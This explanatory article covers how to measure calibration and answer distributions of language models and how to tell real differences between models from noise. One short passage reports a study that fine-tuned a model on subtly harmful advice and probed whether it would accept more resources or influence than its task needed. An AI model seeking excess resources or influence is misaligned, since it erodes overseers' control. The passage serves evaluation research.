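Lower is better for both. The table shows three invented models, each of which gives the same probability to every answer it chooses.

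| | Accuracy | Probability of chosen answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model H | 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Model J | 90% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Models G and H would tie on a leaderboard, but only G's probabilities tell you how far to trust its answers. Model J is as badly calibrated as H and still has the best Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. For a model with accuracy $a$ that always gives the probability $p$, it splits into two parts:

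$$B = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a) .$$

The first part is calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. ECE has the opposite weakness, since a model can score a perfect 0 even when its answers are no better than chance. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) points out that a model that gives every case the overall average is calibrated by definition. On a four-option test, a model could do this by picking at random and always giving its choice a 25% probability.

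A few rankings now reward calibration directly. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis covers models built to choose from fixed options and give each one a probability. Most of its tests award $50 \times (1 + c - (p-c)^2)$ points per question. Under this formula, model G averages 74.5 and model H averages 71.4, although they have the same accuracy.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration

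Ren and colleagues, who also built the capabilities component, tested in 2024 whether more accurate models are better calibrated. They used the Brier score and a measure of calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them. Among post-trained models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.201 with calibration error. Among base models, the correlations were 0.986 and 0.025. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but highly misleading for comparing the calibration of different models. Model J's winning score is an example of how the Brier score can mislead when used to compare models.

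The low correlation is uncertain because the analysis covered only 26 post-trained models. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.20 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.55. A moderate correlation is therefore possible, but not one nearly as strong as that between accuracy and the Brier score. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in post-trained models than in base models.

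### How often models guess when they don't know a fact

Many commercial services return text without probabilities, so testers look at whether a model answers or declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate measures guessing. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

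$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

How often models guess can change a lot without a matching change in what they know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Among open-weight models, GLM-5's rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes to GLM-5 declining to answer more often.

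In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 25.1% and a guessing rate of 28.1% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3, whose weights the company planned to release. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two if partly right answers are rare.

| | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Correct, as share of answers given |
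|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25.1% | 28.1% | 21% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 39% | 26% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 51% | 28% | 63% |

Kimi K3 has the highest guessing rate, but its answers are also the most likely to be right. It attempts many more questions than K2.6 and gets only slightly more wrong. Its guessing rate is higher than K2.6's mainly because it leaves fewer questions unanswered. The guessing rate therefore measures how often a model attempts questions it can't answer correctly, which is related to calibration but not the same thing.

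Models with similar composite scores can differ here too. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, which tied on the Intelligence Index in spring 2026, were also close on AA-Omniscience's index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, scoring +6 and +4. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it hallucinated significantly more than these other open-weight models.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 the same composite score of 32, the highest among models whose weights were already available. The guessing rate counts for only 5% of that score, so even large differences in guessing have little effect on it. If one model guessed on 30% of the questions it couldn't answer and another on 70%, that would change the gap between their scores by only two points, which a small advantage in coding could offset.

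All of these figures are for factual questions, such as the year of a court ruling, where "I don't know" means the model lacks the answer. A model that declines to choose between democracy and the economy is withholding an opinion, and there is no correct answer to judge that response against.

### When the right answer is a split

Suppose 60% of a population chooses democracy and 40% chooses the economy. The best prediction a model can make for a randomly chosen person's answer is 60/40. It can't improve on this by becoming more confident, however much it knows about the population, because the people in it disagree.

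Log loss penalizes a wrong split. For each person, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that person's answer, measured in nats. Its average over the population is the cross-entropy loss that Jo's training minimized.

Model A from the first example, which splits 95/5, has a loss of 0.05 for each person who chooses democracy and 3.00 for each who chooses the economy. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00 = 1.23. The table compares this with the losses of three other predictions.

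| Model's split | Same top answer as the public | Total variation distance | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | Yes | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| 60/40 | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 40/60 | No | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true share of people who choose each answer. Even the best score isn't zero here, since nobody can predict each individual's answer. Model A picks the right majority answer but still does worst on every measure of the whole distribution. A model that picked the wrong majority answer would do better if its predicted shares were less extreme.

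Matching a population question by question is stricter than calibration. Suppose a model predicts 60% for the first option on each of two two-option questions, and the public's actual shares are 40% and 80%. The average share is 60%, which matches the prediction, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the total variation distance between its predictions and the public's answers is 0.20 on each question. A low ECE on survey data can therefore come from errors that cancel out, so researchers need to report the distance for each question as well.

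### Why calibration on facts doesn't carry over

On a question with a correct answer, a probability between 0 and 100% reflects the model's ignorance. As the model learns more, its probabilities should move toward 0 or 100%, and a model that knew everything would be perfectly calibrated, with 100% on every correct answer. On an opinion question, learning more about the public should move the probability of an answer toward the share of the public that gives that answer, which may be 60%.

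Suppose 60% of people answer "democracy" to a question, 40% give the other answer, and a model gives 95/5. If the model is 95% sure that democracy is the more common answer, and such judgments are right 95% of the time, then it is well calibrated about which answer has the majority. But 95/5 greatly overstates the size of that majority. A test made only of keyed questions can't detect this error, because none of its questions has a split like 60/40 as the correct answer.

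Calibration to human disagreement also requires naming a population, since 95/5 could be close to one country's opinions and far from another's.

### Predicting outcomes that nobody can predict with certainty

Cruz and colleagues used census data to test models on this kind of uncertainty. They gave 17 models ten characteristics of each of 160,000 people, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They told the models that the people were US residents surveyed in 2018. Each person has a definite income, but people with the same ten characteristics earn different amounts. XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on 1.5 million other respondents, was almost perfectly calibrated but right only 82% of the time.

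The researchers read the first-token probabilities of the option letters, averaged over both orders, and separately asked the models for a probability between 0 and 1.

| | Accuracy, option letters | ECE, option letters | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 70% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 69% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 68% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, post-trained | 76% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
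| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 82% | 0.00 | – |

The two Llama models are a real example of nearly equal accuracy with different calibration. They were also equally good at ranking people by income. But the base model gave its chosen answers an average probability of about 63%, which was 7 percentage points below its accuracy, while the post-trained model's average was about 91%, 22 points above its accuracy. When models answered by option letter, post-training raised the ECE in six of the eight model pairs that Cruz and colleagues tested.

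Post-trained models gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when they had little information. In one experiment, researchers gave the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, which reveal little about income, then added the other characteristics two at a time. Both versions were appropriately less confident with less information, but the standard deviation of the post-trained model's probabilities ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model. This is consistent with how preference training narrows models' answers to opinion questions.

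The base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, which may be partly an artifact of letter bias and averaging over both orders. The same averaging makes the post-trained models' extreme probabilities more convincing.

Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the post-trained models, though Llama 3 70B hardly benefited. Asking for a number also slightly weakened the models' ability to rank people. Good overall calibration can hide errors for particular groups. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, post-trained Mixtral 8x22B estimated a probability that was on average 0.17 lower for Black people than for Asian people.

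The experiment uses models from 2024 and concerns income, which is a fact about a person rather than an opinion. It still resembles a poll more than a knowledge test does, because a well-calibrated model has to give many answers a middling probability.

### Newer models against a simple lookup

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran a similar test with real opinions. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, and 16 from the World Values Survey. They gave four models the demographic details of each of about 100 respondents per question and asked for the probability that the person would choose each answer. They compared the results with a lookup table, built from half of the real respondents, that gives the share of similar people who chose each answer.

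The table shows the average log loss. The lookup's figures vary because each comparison excludes cases where the model gave no valid answer.

| | US survey: model | US survey: lookup | World survey: model | World survey: lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.03 | 0.80 | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

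No model beat the lookup. On the US questions, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B typically assigned a probability of about 42% to the answer a person actually gave, compared with 44% for the lookup. A gap that small could be noise in a sample of about 1,000 answers, but every model trailed the lookup on both surveys, and the Brier scores showed the same pattern. The small Llama model was clearly worse. It also failed to return usable percentages for 57% of the US cases and 85% of the world cases, so its scores cover only the cases it answered.

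The lookup has an advantage because it draws on thousands of real answers to the question it predicts. Nobody could build one for a question that no survey has asked, which is where a simulation would be most useful. But if a model can't match this simple table on questions with known results, its probabilities on new questions need independent evidence before anyone relies on them.

The same models did well on pooled answers. When Chen and colleagues combined the percentages for the US respondents, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real distribution was only 0.011 to 0.023. Both results can be true partly because models exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

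If 65% of one party and 55% of an equally large one choose democracy, a model that predicts 95% and 25% gets the overall 60% right but is 30 points off for each party. More capable models didn't solve this problem. By the researchers' measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### What a higher temperature can repair

If a model is too confident, the simplest correction is temperature scaling. Researchers choose one temperature $T$ that minimizes the log loss on a set of questions with known answers, then apply it to all the model's probabilities. With two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. Turning 95/5 into 60/40 requires

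$$T = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{\ln(0.60/0.40)} = \frac{2.94}{0.41} \approx 7.3 .$$

This works only on the option probabilities, not on written replies. If the right next word in a reply has a probability of 99% and the other 1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, a temperature of 7.3 lowers its probability to below 0.01%, and the reply turns into gibberish.

The same temperature will not suit every question either. The table adds two invented questions to the first and shows the probability of the public's more common answer.

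| | Public | Model | Model at $T = 7.3$ | Model at $T = 2.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided public | 60% | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| Near-consensus | 95% | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| Divided public, model favors the minority answer | 60% | 5% | 40% | 22% |

The temperature that corrects the model's prediction on the first question makes it wrong on the second, where it was already right. A temperature of about 2.4 minimizes the average log loss across the two questions, reducing it from 0.71 to 0.53. The model is then perfectly calibrated over the pair, since it predicts 77.5% agreement on each and an average of 77.5% of people agree. But it is 17.5 points off on each question, and its average total variation distance is unchanged. No single temperature can do better on both questions, because the model gives them the same probabilities even though the public is divided on one and largely agrees on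 the other.

Temperature scaling cannot change which option the model ranks first. At best, it can move the probabilities on the third question toward 50/50, which removes the error by removing the model's preference for either option.

Using one higher temperature for all questions can still help on average, as it did in Jo's experiment. A separate temperature for each question would correct the spread wherever the model's top answer is right, but choosing it requires knowing how divided people are on that question, which is what the model was supposed to predict.

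## Telling a real difference between two models from noise

Suppose you ask each of two open-weight models 50 times to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The models have the same leaderboard average, but one picks democracy 35 times and the other 30. The models may really differ, but the gap could also come from chance, the order of the options or the servers that ran the models.

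Luck is the easiest of these to calculate. If a model's true share for an option is $p$, the share you observe in $n$ replies has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} ,$$

which is about 7 percentage points for a share of 60% and 50 replies. Both models have such an error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 6.9 = 9.8 points. The observed gap of 10 points is no larger than chance often produces, and only a gap above 19 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. For planning, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses 2.8 standard errors, the size of real difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. Here that is 27 points. With 1,000 replies per model it would be 6.

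### The comparison step by step

1. Write down what you will use the model for and how large a difference would matter.
2. Choose the elicitation method that fits this use, such as sampled replies for what users will see or stated percentages for estimates of public opinion.
3. Record the exact model version, number format, software, chat template, instructions, temperature and reasoning setting, and keep them fixed.
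4. Choose the questions before you see any answers, and give both models the same ones.
5. Put each question in several option orders and wordings. Translate letters back into options before counting.
6. Run everything twice for each model, and count refusals as an outcome.
7. Calculate the distance between the models on each question, compare it with the distance between two runs of one model, and resample the questions to get an interval. Report the results for each option order as well as the average.

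The reasoning setting in step 3 can determine whether two models appear to differ. Kaplan fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, one using only correct answers and the other using a mix in which three quarters were subtly harmful. He then asked both whether they would accept more resources or influence than their task needed. Their rates of acceptable answers differed by 30 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.2 points, which is within the noise, when the models reasoned before answering.

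Step 1 requires a threshold because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) counts two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within a limit set for this purpose. If both models in the first example had picked democracy 30 times, the interval would still run from −16 to +16 points, which is far too wide to call them equivalent to within five points.

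### How far a model is from itself

Two samples from the same model will almost always be some distance apart. Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce that distance to zero, because distances can't be negative and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The table gives the expected total variation distance between two runs of one model, using a normal approximation.

| True answer distribution | 50 replies per run | 200 replies | 1,000 replies |
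|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, 95/5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two options, 60/40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Five options, equal shares | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With 50 replies and five options, a distance of 0.16 between two models may be due to noise alone. The distance to expect from noise also depends on how varied a model's answers are, so you need a separate baseline for each model.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured how much a model's replies vary between samples, using 165 models. He asked in four languages for one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", and for favorite colors and numbers. He then split each model's replies in half and compared the halves using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's replies and 0.463 between two different models. A divergence of about 0.140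 between two models may therefore be noise.

A permutation test checks whether the distance between two models' answers is larger than chance would likely produce. You pool the two models' replies to each question, shuffle them, split them back into two groups and recalculate the distance, then repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes this procedure for checking whether two services run the same model. In simulations with longer texts, its test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes to a model, such as compression, from about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts.

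Subtracting the baseline from the observed distance works for testing whether two models differ, but it underestimates small differences. Suppose two models differ by five percentage points on every two-option question, and each gives 100 replies per question, split near 60/40. The average distance rises only from the baseline of about 0.055 to 0.069, so subtracting gives 0.014 instead of 0.05. Using first-token probabilities avoids this problem if the models nearly always answer with a letter.

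### Why the questions need resampling too

Collecting more replies to the same questions measures a model's answers to them more precisely, but it doesn't show how the scores would change with different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If both models always repeat their answers exactly, rerunning the test will give the same scores, but another set of 100 equally good questions could easily reverse the order, since each score has a standard deviation of 5.

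The US standards agency NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). The two need different uncertainty intervals, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not the second. If your users will only ever ask the 20 questions you tested, you can ignore the error from sampling questions, but a claim about "political questions" in general has to account for it.

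To see how much it matters, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true difference from question to question, $s$ the sampling error of the difference on one question, and $Q$ the number of questions. The average difference then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{Q}} .$$

With 20 questions, 50 replies per model to each question, $\sigma$ = 20 points and $s$ = 9.8 points, the standard error is 5.0 points. Ten times as many replies per question would reduce it only to 4.5, but four times as many questions would halve it to 2.5. Treating each model's 1,000 replies as independent would give 2.2, less than half the correct figure. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, warns against this mistake.

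The usual remedy is a bootstrap over questions. You draw 20 questions at random from your 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, you include all the replies from both models, across every wording and option order. You then calculate the average difference, repeat the process 10,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Kaplan does this with 30 questions in six wordings each, because the wordings of one question are not independent pieces of evidence.

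Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more precise, because any effect a question has on both models cancels out when their scores are subtracted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for this reason. Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models' scores typically need to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if their results are treated as independent. Pairing the results by question and averaging many replies reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

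### Five sources of variation

| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the run with nothing changed | More replies, or exact probabilities |
| Prompt variants | Compare option orders and wordings | Averaging over more variants |
| Choice of questions | Resample whole questions | More questions |
| The human survey | Resample respondents, with the poll's weights | A larger poll |
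| Hosting | Run the same weights on another server | Running both models on one machine |

The largest source of noise depends on the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much different sources contributed to the variance of several evaluations. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for under 3%. On a safety test graded by language models, the choice of judge accounted for 44%. In the paper's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included every source. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance lies before the full run. For opinion questions, the pilot should include option order, which changes answers much more than wording does.

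The human survey matters only if you are asking which model is closer to the public. Its error cancels out of that comparison when both models are on the same side of the public, but not when they are on opposite sides. Suppose a poll puts support for democracy at 60% when the true figure is 62%. If the models' figures are 50% and 55%, both are two points further from the public than they appear, and the second is still five points closer. If their figures are 55% and 65%, they appear equally close, but the true distances are 7 and 3 points.

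### The same weights on different servers

Downloading a model's weights fixes its parameters, but not everything that affects its answers. Many people instead use open-weight models through hosting companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that a provider may compress or fine-tune a model, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or change the default temperature without changing the model's name.

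In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 gave different answer distributions from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and its replies seemed less varied. Those services have probably changed since, but the problem persists. Moonshot AI traced many odd benchmark scores for its open-weight models to wrong decoding settings, such as temperature. It then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies', according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6.

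Bruckner's data from July 2026 are the closest evidence for questions without a correct answer. He compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. Their median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between a model and itself and 0.463 between different models. Some of the increase over 0.140 may be sampling noise, since small providers contributed few replies. Still, 10 of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models, and two providers' versions of Llama-3.2-3B were 0.716 apart. Conversely, Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model.

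Smaller differences arise even when nobody changes the model. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process several people's requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. Your answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect the output. Results were nearly reproducible with 32-bit numbers and least stable with BF16, a common 16-bit format.

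In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, always taking the most probable token. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. The texts usually first differed at a token where the top two candidates were almost tied.

This is much less alarming for an answer distribution. In the small model that Du and colleagues studied most closely, the change of format typically moved the scores used to compute the probabilities by about 0.026. If the errors in two options' scores are independent, that moves a 50/50 split by about 0.9 percentage points. But at temperature 0, an error this small can reverse the answer to a close question, just as compression can. Larger shifts are also possible. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about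 3 points between servers.

### What consistency scores measure

Some benchmark researchers now report stability alongside accuracy. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, gave models the same keyed questions with ten different prompts, with the options reordered, and with five random seeds. Their consistency rate is the share of all pairs of answers to a question that agree, averaged over the questions:

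$$CR = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{k \in Q} \frac{\text{agreeing pairs of answers to } k}{\text{all pairs of answers to } k} .$$

If a model picks democracy under eight prompts and the economy under two, 29 of the 45 pairs of replies agree (28 on democracy and 1 on the economy), or 64%. Kamal and colleagues measured the share of the most common answer, which would be 80% for the same replies, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

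The consistency rate doesn't measure whether answers are right. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both scored 76% when MMLU-Pro's answer options were reordered, although Llama-3.1 was 9.6 points more accurate. Qwen2-7B, the smallest model tested, had low accuracy but the highest consistency across random seeds, at 92.5% on MMLU-Pro.

On opinion questions, a model can get a perfect consistency score without responding to the question at all. A model that always answers "A" has a consistency rate of 100% over ten wordings that list the options in the same order. If five of the ten prompts swap two options, the model picks democracy five times and the economy five times. Then 20 of the 45 pairs of answers match, so the rate drops to 44%. But the rate stays at 100% if the researcher compares the letters rather than the options they stand for.

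Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, build consistency into the accuracy score itself. They make up to 26 versions of a five-option question by shuffling the options, removing wrong ones or replacing a wrong one with "none of the above". If $M$ is ordinary accuracy and $F$ is the share of questions a model gets right in every version, the adjusted score is

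$$\text{CoRA} = M \times \big(1-(M-F)\big) .$$

A model with 70% accuracy that gets only 40% of questions right in every version scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. A model that always answers "A" scores only about 0.19 when the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, because $M$ is 0.25 and $F$ is close to 0.

The method doesn't work for opinion questions because both $M$ and $F$ need a correct answer. The alterations are also a problem, since removing a wrong answer doesn't change the correct one, but removing "equally concerned and excited" from a poll question changes which opinions people can express. Shuffling is the only alteration that still works, provided the options have no natural order.

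### A worked comparison with invented data

Models K and L both average 70 on a leaderboard. The developer of a discussion app wants to know whether the two models would answer its users differently, and decides that an average distance below 0.05 between their answer distributions wouldn't matter. She puts 40 two-option questions to both models through hosting companies. She does two runs per model, and each run collects 100 replies per question, half in each option order and spread over five wordings.

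She notices the democracy question because it has the largest gap. In the usual order, K picks democracy in 42 of 50 replies and L in 30.

| Check | Result | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error on the democracy question | 84% against 60%, a gap of 24 points (95% interval 7 to 41) | Yes |
| Correction for having looked at 40 questions | p-value of 0.006, but it must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125 | No |
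| Both option orders | Reversed: 36% against 58%. Average: 60% against 59% | No |
| Same-model baseline, all 40 questions | Distance of 0.11 between models, 0.05 between runs of one model | Yes |
| Resampling the questions | Excess over the baseline of 0.06 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09) | Yes |
| Hosted models against downloaded weights | Distance of 0.10 for K and 0.05 for L | No |

The second check matters because 40 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time if the tests were independent and the models identical. The third check shows that the gap she noticed arises because K strongly favors whichever option comes first, while L hardly does.

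The next two checks point to a real difference across the whole set of questions. Hosted L's answers differ from those of its downloaded weights no more than two runs of one model differ from each other. Hosted K's answers differ twice as much, so K's hosting company seems to have changed something.

She therefore runs both sets of weights on her own machine. Nearly all the probability is on the option letters, so she compares first-token distributions. Averaged over both orders, the distance between K and L is 0.02, with a 90% interval from 0.015 to 0.025, well below her limit of 0.05. K still favors the first option, giving democracy 85% when it is listed first and 35% when it is listed second. She can use either model if her app shuffles the options, but if it always lists democracy first, K will give her users more answers supporting democracy than L will.
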